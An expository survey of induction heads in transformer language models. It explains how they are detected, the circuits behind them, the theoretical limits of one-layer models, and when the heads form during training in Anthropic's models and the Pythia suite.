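# Recurrence of induction heads across model families, sizes and architectures

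## Induction heads and how they are detected

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It continues repeated text. When the current word has already occurred in a passage, the head finds the earlier occurrence and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named the component in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, after finding it in transformers with only two layers, far smaller than any model in practical use. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reported such heads in models of many sizes, including one with 13 billion parameters.

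Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a network computes by examining its internal parts. Induction heads have become a standard example in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, uses them as a case study in three chapters. Part of their appeal is that they seem to appear everywhere. Researchers analyse networks one at a time, which takes a lot of labour, and the work is worth much more if the findings carry over to networks nobody has examined. Whether induction heads show that findings carry over depends on what exactly recurs across networks and how researchers detect it.

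### What an attention head does

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token at every position. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the network then adds its result to the vector at each position, and Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at each position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

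A standard layer has two parts. One of them, the MLP, works on each position separately. The other consists of several attention heads running in parallel, and these are what move information from one position to another. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the position that receives information, and a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ at every position that might supply it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the weights are

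$$A_h(i,j) = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'})}$$

so that for each $i$ they add up to one over the current and earlier positions. Two more matrices settle what the head does with these weights. It computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position, mixes the values in the proportions $A_h(i,j)$, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

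A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its values and output determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable. Two heads can have identical attention patterns and write quite different things, so identifying an induction head requires measuring both.

### One prediction, token by token

Olsson and colleagues use an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the phrase "The Dursleys" occurs several times. Their models split it into the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". Suppose the phrase first appears at positions 1 to 4, and "The Durs" appears again at positions 101 to 103. The model must then predict the token at position 104.

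A previous-token head in an early layer acts first. At each position, it attends to the token one step back and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The token before position 4 is *urs*, so the residual stream at position 4 now encodes both its own token and *urs*.

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 103 the current token is "urs", and the head's query encodes that. Its keys come from the information that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 4 encodes "comes after *urs*". The query matches this key, so most of the attention goes to position 4. The value at that position encodes the token "leys", and the output matrix uses it to raise the logit for "leys".

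The head attends to the token "leys" because of the token before it. The identity of "leys" itself has almost no influence until the head copies it. This also explains why an ordinary single-layer transformer cannot contain an induction head. In one layer, the attention weight between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions, so the head cannot use the token just before the source. An earlier head has to supply that information. This arrangement, in which one head's output feeds a later head's keys, is called K-composition. In a variant called Q-composition, the output feeds the later head's queries.

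When the current token has not occurred earlier, the heads in the two-layer model attend to a special token at the start of the text and add almost nothing. When it has, they copy even if copying is a mistake. The same passage mentions "Mrs Potter" for the first time after both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley". Olsson and colleagues found that predictions of "Potter" here got worse during the phase change, the short period early in training when induction heads form, while predictions of "leys" got much better. The heads apply the same rule to any pair of tokens A and B, rather than using a stored table of which words tend to follow which.

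Real heads are often more complex than this. The passage also contains the singular "Dursley", so a head that matched only one token would find "urs" followed sometimes by "ley" and sometimes by "leys". Olsson and colleagues often saw heads that match loosely over several preceding tokens, which is enough to tell "The Durs" from "Mrs Durs".

### The definition of 2022

The 2021 paper identified induction heads by analysing the weights of small models without MLPs. It never quite fixed what the term covered; Olsson and colleagues later described their earlier usage as a label for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They also wanted to look for the heads in large models with MLPs, where reading the weights is much harder. So they chose a definition that refers to behaviour alone. An induction head is a head that shows two properties on a repeated sequence of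 random tokens:

- *Prefix matching*: the head attends to the token that would come next if the earlier pattern repeated.
- *Copying*: the head's output raises the logit of the token to which it attends.

The paper's formal wording of prefix matching has caused some confusion. Since a correction in September 2022, it has described the head as attending to tokens "followed by" the current one, which literally means the token *before* the earlier A. The accompanying explanation, used above, correctly describes the head as attending to the token after that A.

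The test uses random tokens because in ordinary text a head can show the same behaviour for other reasons. It might attend to "sat" after "cat" because cats often sit, without using the earlier sentence, or it might be a plain copying head, which attends to any earlier word that could plausibly come next. In a string of random tokens, no token is more likely than any other to follow the current one, so the next token is predictable only if the string has occurred before. Elhage and colleagues had already used a random sequence, repeated three times, as probably the hardest test they could give their heads. Such a sequence is also very different from the training data, so a head that passes the test is following a fairly general rule.

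Both properties vary continuously across heads. A group of heads scores clearly above the rest, but counting induction heads still requires choosing a threshold.

### The prefix-matching score

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) uses a simple score to measure how strongly a head behaves as a previous-token head. The score is the average of $A_h(i, i-1)$, the attention weight from each token to the one before it. The prefix-matching score averages attention weights in the same way, but to a different target token.

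Take $L$ different random tokens and repeat the sequence $R$ times. For each position $i$ from the second copy onwards, let $T(i)$ be the set of positions that come directly after an earlier occurrence of the token at $i$. These are the positions $i - L + 1$, $i - 2L + 1$ and so on, as far back as the text goes. The score of head $h$ is

$$P_h = \frac{1}{L(R-1)} \sum_{i=L+1}^{LR} \; \sum_{j \in T(i)} A_h(i,j)$$

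It ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the four-token sequence "cup", "rain", "seven", "oak" occurs twice, and a head produces the weights in the last column.

| Position | Current token | Earlier occurrence | Target | Weight on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | cup | 1 | 2 (rain) | 0.90 |
| 6 | rain | 2 | 3 (seven) | 0.80 |
| 7 | seven | 3 | 4 (oak) | 0.70 |
| 8 | oak | 4 | 5 (cup) | 0.60 |

The score is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.75. A head that put all its weight on the earlier copy of the *same* token (position 1 for "cup", for example) would score 0, because each target is one position later. A pure previous-token head would also score 0. A head that spread its weight evenly over all positions up to the current one would score about 0.16, which is that high only because the text is so short.

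Olsson and colleagues repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times, excluding the most and least common tokens, and average over ten such sequences. At that length, a head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.03. They also put a start-of-sequence token in front, since heads attend to it when nothing matches. They describe the score as the average of all the relevant attention entries. With four copies, however, each token has one target on its second appearance, two on its third and three on its fourth, so six entries share at most three units of attention. A plain average could not exceed 0.5, yet the paper reports scores as high as 0.94. The published numbers must therefore come from adding up the weights at each position before averaging, as the formula above does, or from counting a single earlier copy.

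### The copying score

A high prefix-matching score shows where a head attends but not what it writes. Trott similarly notes that the attention pattern of a previous-token head is necessary for its function but does not establish that the head performs that function.

For the second half of the definition, Olsson and colleagues run the head on 25 random tokens and take the vector it adds to the residual stream. They convert this vector into its direct effect on the logits, ignoring later layers. They subtract the mean from these effects and keep only the increases. Then they calculate what share of the total increase across the tokens in the sample goes to the token the head attends to, and rescale it to run from −1, where the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, where it raises only that token's logit.

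Because the copying score ignores the later layers, it can miss copying that depends on them. Three heads from Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model illustrate this. One mainly repeats text word for word, and scores 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another picks out examples of the same category in a made-up labelling task, and scores 0.94 for prefix matching and 0.69 for copying. The third attends from a French or German sentence to the corresponding place in the English version, and scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process this head's output further before it affects the prediction. A low copying score is therefore weaker evidence than a low prefix-matching score that a head is not an induction head. However, a study that reports only prefix matching tests only half of the definition.

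### Two meanings of in-context learning

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their proposed link to in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The measure that Olsson and colleagues use compares loss at two places in a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. They take texts of 512 tokens and compare the average loss at the 50th token with that at the 500th:

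$$\text{in-context learning} = \text{loss}_{50} - \text{loss}_{500}$$

The paper also uses the reverse order, which flips the sign. Its larger trained models reach about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. This means the probability they give the right token is, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The choice of 50 and 500 is somewhat arbitrary, but the paper reports that other positions lead to the same conclusions. A more serious limitation is that the number combines everything that makes late tokens easier to predict, from a repeated surname to an established topic.

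The other measure is few-shot accuracy, which became prominent with OpenAI's GPT-3. The prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by an unsolved case, and the score is the share of unsolved cases the model gets right. After "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:" the answer is "chien", which literal copying cannot supply because the word does not appear in the prompt. An induction head could help only by matching and copying something more abstract than tokens. Olsson and colleagues expect the two measures to correlate on average, but a head that accounts for most of the first could still contribute little to the second.

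### Universality, strong and weak

The idea that different networks learn the same things predates the discovery of induction heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called it universality and made it the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a property of the input that some direction in the network's activity represents, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

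Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from four image models of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network). Units that respond to curves, and others that respond to a boundary between coarse and fine texture, appeared in all four. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such low-level features were the rule or the exception. Two units in different networks can be highly correlated and still compute different things, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs would. To establish universality, they said, researchers would have to characterise the features themselves and then show that the same structure of weights connects them in each network. If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could hope to compile a "periodic table" of features. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that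 these stopped changing every year.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the universality hypothesis. In the strong version, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways, while in the weak version, models share underlying principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. The paper tests both versions on a task small enough to understand completely. The network receives two elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of rearranging five objects, and must output the element equivalent to applying one and then the other.

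The networks solved the task by multiplying matrices. Any finite group has several basic ways, called irreducible representations, of assigning a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. A trained network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and compares the product with each candidate answer using the trace, a quantity that is largest for the correct answer. Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm across different groups, architectures and random starting points. However, which representations a network used, how many, and in what order it learned them varied from run to run. The researchers took these results as compelling evidence for the weak form and against the strong one.

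The weak form is hard to test in language models because there is no complete list of the circuits they might use. In the group task, such a list can be derived mathematically, so "the same principle" has a precise meaning. If the principle behind induction heads is just "use earlier text to predict later text", every competent language model satisfies it, and the hypothesis is almost uninformative and can't be tested until someone specifies what has to be the same.

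### Five ways in which induction heads could recur

Trott considers this problem for circuits in general and proposes five axes along which two circuits might correspond: their function, when they develop in training, their position in the network, their relations to other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. A slightly different division better fits the available evidence on induction heads. It separates what a head or network does from where the head attends, because different tests measure the two, and it merges Trott's last two axes into one question about mechanism.

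| Respect | What is the same | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | After A B … A, B becomes more likely | Predictions on repeated random tokens; for a single head, the copying score |
| Attention pattern | Some head attends from the second A to B | Prefix-matching score |
| Mechanism in the weights | An earlier head supplies the preceding token, and the later head matches on it and copies | Products of the weight matrices |
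| Time in training | The heads form after a similar amount of training data | Scores on saved snapshots of the model |
| Place in the network | The heads sit at a similar depth | Layer number, or layer as a fraction of total depth |

The position of a head can be compared across separately trained networks only by its layer's depth, because heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. There is no reason for the third head of a layer to have the same function in two such networks.

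Models that are alike in one respect may differ in another. A network with no attention heads might still continue a repeated sequence, showing the same behaviour without the attention pattern. Heads can also form at similar times but in different layers. Trott followed previous-token heads through the training of Pythia, a public suite of language models, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes. The heads appeared at very similar times, after roughly two billion tokens, but the layers in which they appeared varied considerably more.

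Trott counts induction heads as promising on four of the original axes, and says that they share their relations to other heads "by definition", because an induction head is part of an induction circuit. That is true if one defines the head by its circuit, as the 2021 paper in effect did, but it is an open question under the behavioural definition of 2022. A head can pass both tests on random tokens regardless of what supplies its keys, and most surveys of large models apply only those tests. Strong universality requires at least that the models share the same mechanism, so high scores on these tests would not prove it, however many models were tested.

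## What taking small transformers apart shows about the mechanism

The 2022 tests measure what a head does, but more than one circuit could produce the same scores, so researchers have to examine a model's weights to find out which circuit it uses. This is much easier in a transformer without MLPs. With the attention weights held fixed, the logits of such a model are a linear function of its input tokens, so the computation splits into a sum of separate paths from input to output. Elhage and colleagues used this to take apart models with one or two attention layers, typically with twelve heads per layer and 768 numbers per position in the residual stream.

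### What a single layer learns

Let $W_E$ be the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the final vectors into logits. Apart from the treatment of position, two products describe a head in a one-layer model completely:

$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E$$

Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier token. The second gives the change in every logit when the head attends to a particular token. With a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

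Such a head can only learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely. One table links A to B and the other links A to C, which limits the patterns the head can learn. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors in the trained weights.

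Most heads in the one-layer models were plain copying heads. A table fixed in training determined which tokens counted as plausible continuations, regardless of the text. These models came closest to induction with words that the tokeniser splits when no space precedes them. At the fragment "R", some heads attended back to an earlier " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

### The eigenvalue test

Nobody can inspect billions of entries by eye, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarize whether a head copies. An eigenvector of the second table, $M$, is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$. When the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to that combination raises its own logits. A copying matrix should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in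 the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree.

The test can mislead. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated the test as strong evidence rather than proof. Other measures, such as the diagonal entries, gave the same result for these heads.

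### How two layers produce induction

A head in the second layer computes its queries and keys from a residual stream to which the first layer has already added something. Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and suppose a previous-token head in the first layer attends entirely one step back. If $P$ is the product of its output and value matrices, then the stream at position $j$ is $x_j = e_j + P e_{j-1}$, leaving out the other heads. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the later head, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ becomes

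$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{j-1} + e_{i-1}^\top P^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_{i-1}^\top P^\top W_{QK} P\, e_{j-1}$$

A one-layer model has only the first term. The second term, K-composition, compares the current token with the token *before* the source. If $W_{QK}P$ gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head attends from the second "urs" to "leys", because the token before "leys" is also "urs". The third term is Q-composition, and the fourth uses the earlier head on both the query and key sides.

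To see which of these a trained model used, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of each first-layer head's output each second-layer head read. For each pair of heads, they divided the size of the product of the heads' matrices by the product of their individual sizes, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they analysed, one first-layer head stood out. It attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads, read its output through their keys.

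They then applied the eigenvalue test to two matrices for each induction head, the matching matrix in the K-composition term and the copying matrix. All the induction heads scored strongly positive on both. This is slightly circular, because the researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. But a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues, so picking the heads this way did not guarantee a positive result.

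A software bug had affected the composition measurements, and a later correction showed more links between heads. The link to the previous-token head was as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested the account on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. In causal scrubbing, the experimenter specifies which paths through a network matter, replaces what flows along the others with values from unrelated texts, and measures how much of the model's performance remains. According to *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months at Redwood, the previous-token path is probably the best single path for explaining these heads, but they use many more,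 whose function is unclear. Some of them appear to match longer prefixes. The post leaves open whether the two-head account is mostly right with details missing, or only a small part of what happens.

A typical head in these models also has limited capacity, since it passes information through 64 numbers, far fewer than the tokens it has to tell apart. *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity?* points out that the previous-token head has to compress A and the induction head B, and that the rule works for arbitrary pairs only if this compression is surprisingly good. Quick experiments in the same post, again on a two-layer transformer, suggest that the ideal mechanism is incomplete.

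### Why one layer cannot do this cheaply

In a single-layer model, nothing at "leys" records that "urs" came before it. A head at the second "urs" can easily find the first one because the tokens match, but the value stored there encodes "urs", which is useless as a prediction. The head can't find "leys" by position either, because that would require locating the match first. The model can only collect a weighted average of the whole text and extract the answer at the output stage, so the average must hold nearly everything in the text.

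Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem. In their task, the model must output, for each token, whatever followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a special symbol if there was none. Let a one-layer transformer have $h$ heads and embedding dimension $m$, and compute with $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the task for all sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

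$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The proof uses a game for two people. Alice holds $k$ bits $f_1, \ldots, f_k$. Bob holds a number $i^*$ and has to name the bit $f_{i^*}$ after a single message from Alice. Since she does not know his number, she has to send at least $k$ bits. Now they interleave their information in one sequence:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \ldots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

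Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and all his other symbols to 0. The final "?" has then occurred once before, followed by $f_{i^*}$, so a model that solves the task outputs the bit Bob needs. An attention head's output is a weighted average, and Alice can compute her share of it without Bob. For each head, she sends the weighted average over her own symbols, which is $m$ numbers, and the total weight of those symbols. Bob adds his share and finishes the computation. Alice's message takes $hmp$ bits, up to a constant factor, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$.

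The argument does not work for two layers, because the first layer has already mixed Alice's symbols with Bob's before the second takes its average. Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and about $\log n$ bits of precision if the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers can also represent a version of induction that matches the last $k$ tokens, for any $k$.

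The theorem holds however the model encodes tokens and positions and whatever it does after the attention layer, so adding an MLP would not help. It also applies to behaviour rather than to a particular circuit. Theorists often use "induction head" to mean the task itself. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for example, defines the induction head as a function from strings to strings.

The bound is weak at realistic sizes, though. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has $hmp = 147{,}456$, while the models of Elhage and colleagues read at most 2,048 tokens, so the theorem does not rule out induction in such a model. The evidence that ordinary one-layer models fail to learn induction is experimental. Elhage and colleagues found no induction heads in their one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite work by Bietti and others in which one-layer models were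 hard to train on the task. Olsson and colleagues got induction from a single layer by letting each key include the preceding token, so the obstacle is specific to the standard design.

### A second circuit in GPT-2

There is a second two-layer solution besides K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of it in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and call it pointer arithmetic. In the Dursley example, the current "urs" is at position 103 and the earlier one is at position 3. A head in an earlier layer attends from 103 back to 3 and copies the *position* encoded there. The induction head's query then shifts this position from 3 to 4, and the head attends to the token at position 4. If the model encodes positions as points on circles, as many models do, a shift by one is a rotation, which the query and key matrices can perform.

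*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets out both circuits step by step. They differ in the following ways.

| | K-composition | Q-composition |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier head attends | from "leys" to the "urs" before it | from the second "urs" to the first |
| It copies | the identity of that token | the position of that token |
| It changes | the key at the source | the query at the current position |
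| The induction head matches | the current token with the stored token | the stored position plus one with the source's own position |

The Q-composition circuit needs position information in the residual stream, because a head can copy only what is there. GPT-2 provides this by adding a position vector to each token's embedding. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained add positional information only when they compute queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but never enters the values. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, has the same property. Models that use either method therefore cannot implement the circuit as described.

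Both circuits make the induction head attend to the same position and copy the same token, so the prefix-matching and copying scores do not distinguish them. A single model may contain both. *Talking Heads* (2024) studies K-composition in GPT-2 between a previous-token head (layer 4, head 11) and an induction head (layer 5, head 5).

A third arrangement appears in masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. At a hidden position, the model has no current token to match. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports that a first-layer head supplies the neighbouring token both to the query at the hidden position and to the key at the source. This is the fourth term in the expansion above. Some heads match on the token before the hidden position and others on the token after it. The copying is recognisable but imperfect.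 One of these induction heads gave the copied token the highest logit in the full vocabulary for only about one token in five.

Finding the same behaviour in many models is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than it seems, partly because the circuit depends on choices that engineers make for other reasons, such as how to encode position.

### Which solution training finds

Weight analysis describes a finished circuit but doesn't explain why training produced it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied that question in a setting simple enough for proofs. The model reads $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. The researchers first trained a conventional two-layer attention-only transformer on a version of this task and found the K-composition circuit clearly visible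 in its weights. They then built a simplified version in which each layer's output goes into its own part of the residual stream instead of being added to what is already there.

If items, labels and positions are vectors of length $D$, this simplified model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 for $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, regardless of the model's size. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, every training step averages over the whole data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. The last assumption means that rotating all the items, for example, doesn't change the task, so it can't change the average training step either. Only very simple matrices are unchanged by every such rotation, and 19 numbers, which the paper calls pseudo-parameters, describe them all.

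Three of the 19 grew large in training. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the query attend to the label whose stored item matches, and the third sends the retrieved label to the output. Together they form an induction circuit. Muşat and colleagues then held the other 16 at zero and trained only these three. The circuit formed as before, but slightly sooner, so its formation did not depend on the other 16.

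The 19 numbers can also implement the position-copying circuit. One of them can make the query attend to its own earlier copy, and another can match the position found there to the position of the label, but neither grew large during training. In this setting, at least, both circuits were available to gradient descent, and it learned the one with K-composition.

Muşat and colleagues also proved the order in which the three parameters grow, with only those parameters free and a few further assumptions, such as mutually perpendicular inputs. The output comes first, then the matching, and the previous-token step last. The matching relies on what the previous-token step supplies, but it can start earlier because an untrained first layer averages over the preceding tokens, and this average already contains a faint trace of the right item. The total time grows with the square of $N$, so twice as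 many pairs take roughly four times as long.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, studied the question experimentally in less simplified models. They replaced tokens with freshly drawn random vectors. The last vector in each sequence is correlated with one earlier vector at an unknown position, and the model must predict a noisy transformation of the vector that follows it. The model has nothing to memorise and can identify the matching vector only by the correlation. They trained networks of the Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs, with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some runs failed, but every run that solved the task had strong previous-token and induction heads, with the previous-token heads always in an earlier layer. The GPT-2 design normally keeps positions in the residual stream, so the GPT-2 networks too could probably have copied positions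 instead.

This comes close to showing that transformers need the circuit for this task, but the evidence is a pattern across training runs, on a task built to exclude shortcuts. The learned circuit was quite general. When Gonon and colleagues froze a trained model's attention layers and replaced only its input and output layers, the model learned to classify handwritten characters from a few examples. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed. They also show theoretically that, under certain conditions, successful training makes the matching ever sharper. But this analysis starts with the previous-token head already built in, so it cannot explain why that head forms.

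### Why the change can be abrupt

In the experiments of Gonon and colleagues, the scores of both kinds of head stayed near chance while the loss was flat, then rose to almost 1 as the loss dropped. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the previous-token head, which is half of the circuit. They trained a single attention layer to output the token one step back, and calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and the random distribution of the initial weights. The two candidates are attending equally to every token and attending only to the previous one.

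With ordinary attention, the most probable pattern switches from the first to the second all at once, at around 300 training sequences in their main example. The theory predicts no warning sign before the switch. Networks trained in the usual way switched at the same point. When Lavie and colleagues replaced the exponential function in the attention formula with a linear one, the network learned to attend equally to everything early on, and shifted only gradually towards the previous token as the data increased. The abruptness therefore comes from the exponential and its normalisation, rather than from the task.

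Lavie and colleagues varied the amount of training data between runs rather than following one run over time, and they trained the network directly to copy the previous token. A language model is not trained directly on this task and has to learn it because the result is useful to a later layer. They name a two-layer model as the obvious next step, partly to find out whether the induction head changes the character of the transition. The growth times that Muşat and colleagues derived do not settle this, because a sudden switch and a smooth one can follow the same timescale, as Lavie and colleagues note of such results.

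### From small models to large ones

These analyses show that a two-layer circuit can perform induction, that it is far smaller than any one-layer solution for long texts, and that training readily produces it in several settings. The circuit is therefore a reasonable first guess for any transformer with induction heads. But almost all the detailed weight analysis and theory leaves out the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP could alter what the previous-token head wrote before the induction head reads it, or do part of the matching itself.

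Elhage and colleagues stated in 2021 that large models also build their induction heads on K-composition with a previous-token head. In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks a model's weights into simple components and examines what each responds to. It follows the link between the two GPT-2 heads mentioned above on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". At "went", the previous-token head records that the preceding token was a name, specifically John, and the induction head reads this record. GPT-2 has MLP layers, so the K-composition link does occur in a complete transformer, though the evidence covers only one pair of heads and one kind of sentence.

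The same induction head also shows how little the behavioural tests reveal about a head's role. *Some common confusion about induction heads* reports that it is among the top 10% of GPT-2's heads on both prefix matching and copying. Yet in these sentences it mainly provides input to later heads that determine which name should come next, rather than raising the logit of the token it attends to. According to the post, it is far too optimistic to infer how a head in layer 28 of a ten-billion-parameter model works from its behaviour on random tokens, when the two-head account is already incomplete for a two-layer model.

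## When induction heads appear in Anthropic's models and the Pythia suite

Researchers cannot yet read the complete induction circuit out of a large model's weights, but they can look for its effects during training by scoring the attention heads in snapshots, or checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals. The claim that models of very different sizes acquire induction heads after training on the same amount of text goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who made it the first of their six arguments in 2022. If true, this regularity would be worth explaining, although similar timing would not prove that the models share the same circuit.

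### Anthropic's 34 models

The team at the AI company Anthropic analysed 34 decoder-only transformers, the standard design, which predicts each token from the ones before it. Two series of small models had one to six layers, one series with MLPs and the other without. The team trained each small model on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots, one every 50 steps. A third series, which the paper calls full-scale, ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The remaining models used the small designs with other training data or had altered architectures.

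For each snapshot, Olsson and colleagues computed every head's prefix-matching score and the model's in-context gain (the drop in loss from the 50th token to the 500th). Early in training the gain was below 0.15 nats, so the models predicted the 500th token only slightly better than the 50th. Then, within a narrow window, the gain rose to roughly 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that over 75% of the final gain forms in this window, which implies a starting value below 0.1 nats.

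In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads also rose sharply. The training loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster again, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues report that this was the only place where the curve bent that way. Because the loss is averaged over every kind of token, learning a skill such as arithmetic would have only a tiny effect on it, so a visible bump means that predictions changed on a large scale.

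They also checked whether the predictions changed in kind. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded how well every snapshot predicted each one. They then reduced each snapshot's 10,000 numbers to the two directions along which the snapshots differed most. On the resulting map, each model traced a path as it trained, and the paths turned sharply during the window. The paper calls these four changes together the phase change.

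All the models with two or more layers went through the change, from the smallest to the one with 13 billion parameters. The one-layer models formed no induction heads, their loss had no bump, and their in-context gain never grew much.

The researchers located the window by finding where the in-context gain rose fastest, so the gain falls inside it by construction. This makes the coincidence slightly less striking than a list of four simultaneous events suggests. The finding is that the heads, the bump and the turn fall there too.

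Olsson and colleagues were puzzled that, after the phase change, the gain between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one, at 0.4 nats. Larger models do predict better at every position, but most of their advantage over smaller ones appears within the first ten tokens of a text, and this measure starts at the 50th. A model can still be developing while the gain stays constant, because keeping the same distance between the 50th and the 500th token probably becomes harder as the model gets better at the 50th, and mechanisms other than induction heads may contribute more and more. The researchers therefore consider the link between induction heads and in-context learning more solid at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

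### How firm the date is

The main text of the paper gives the window as roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is perhaps 1–2% of training for the large models. Later authors repeat this figure. Barez and colleagues still give it in their November 2026 survey, but only for the models of 2022. For the small models, the paper's technical details put the change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the first range only between 2.5 and 3 billion.

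The data for the second range are better. The small models' snapshots are about 50 million tokens apart, so dozens fall inside the window. The full-scale models have only 15 snapshots each, and the largest has 14, taken at steps 32, 64, 128 and so on. In the models of up to 810 million parameters, snapshots fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. The gaps there are wider in the two largest models, because the number of tokens per step rose after step 2,048. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that events coinciding across only 15 snapshots are weaker evidence.

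The main text reports that the phase change does not appear to correspond to any scheduled change in training settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. It usually starts near zero and rises during a warm-up period. In the small models, warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, well into the range of 1 to 3 billion in which the phase change happens. Warm-up may have nothing to do with the phase change, but these training runs can't rule out that it affected the timing. The other scheduled change, a reduction in weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, came too late to affect the phase change in the small models.

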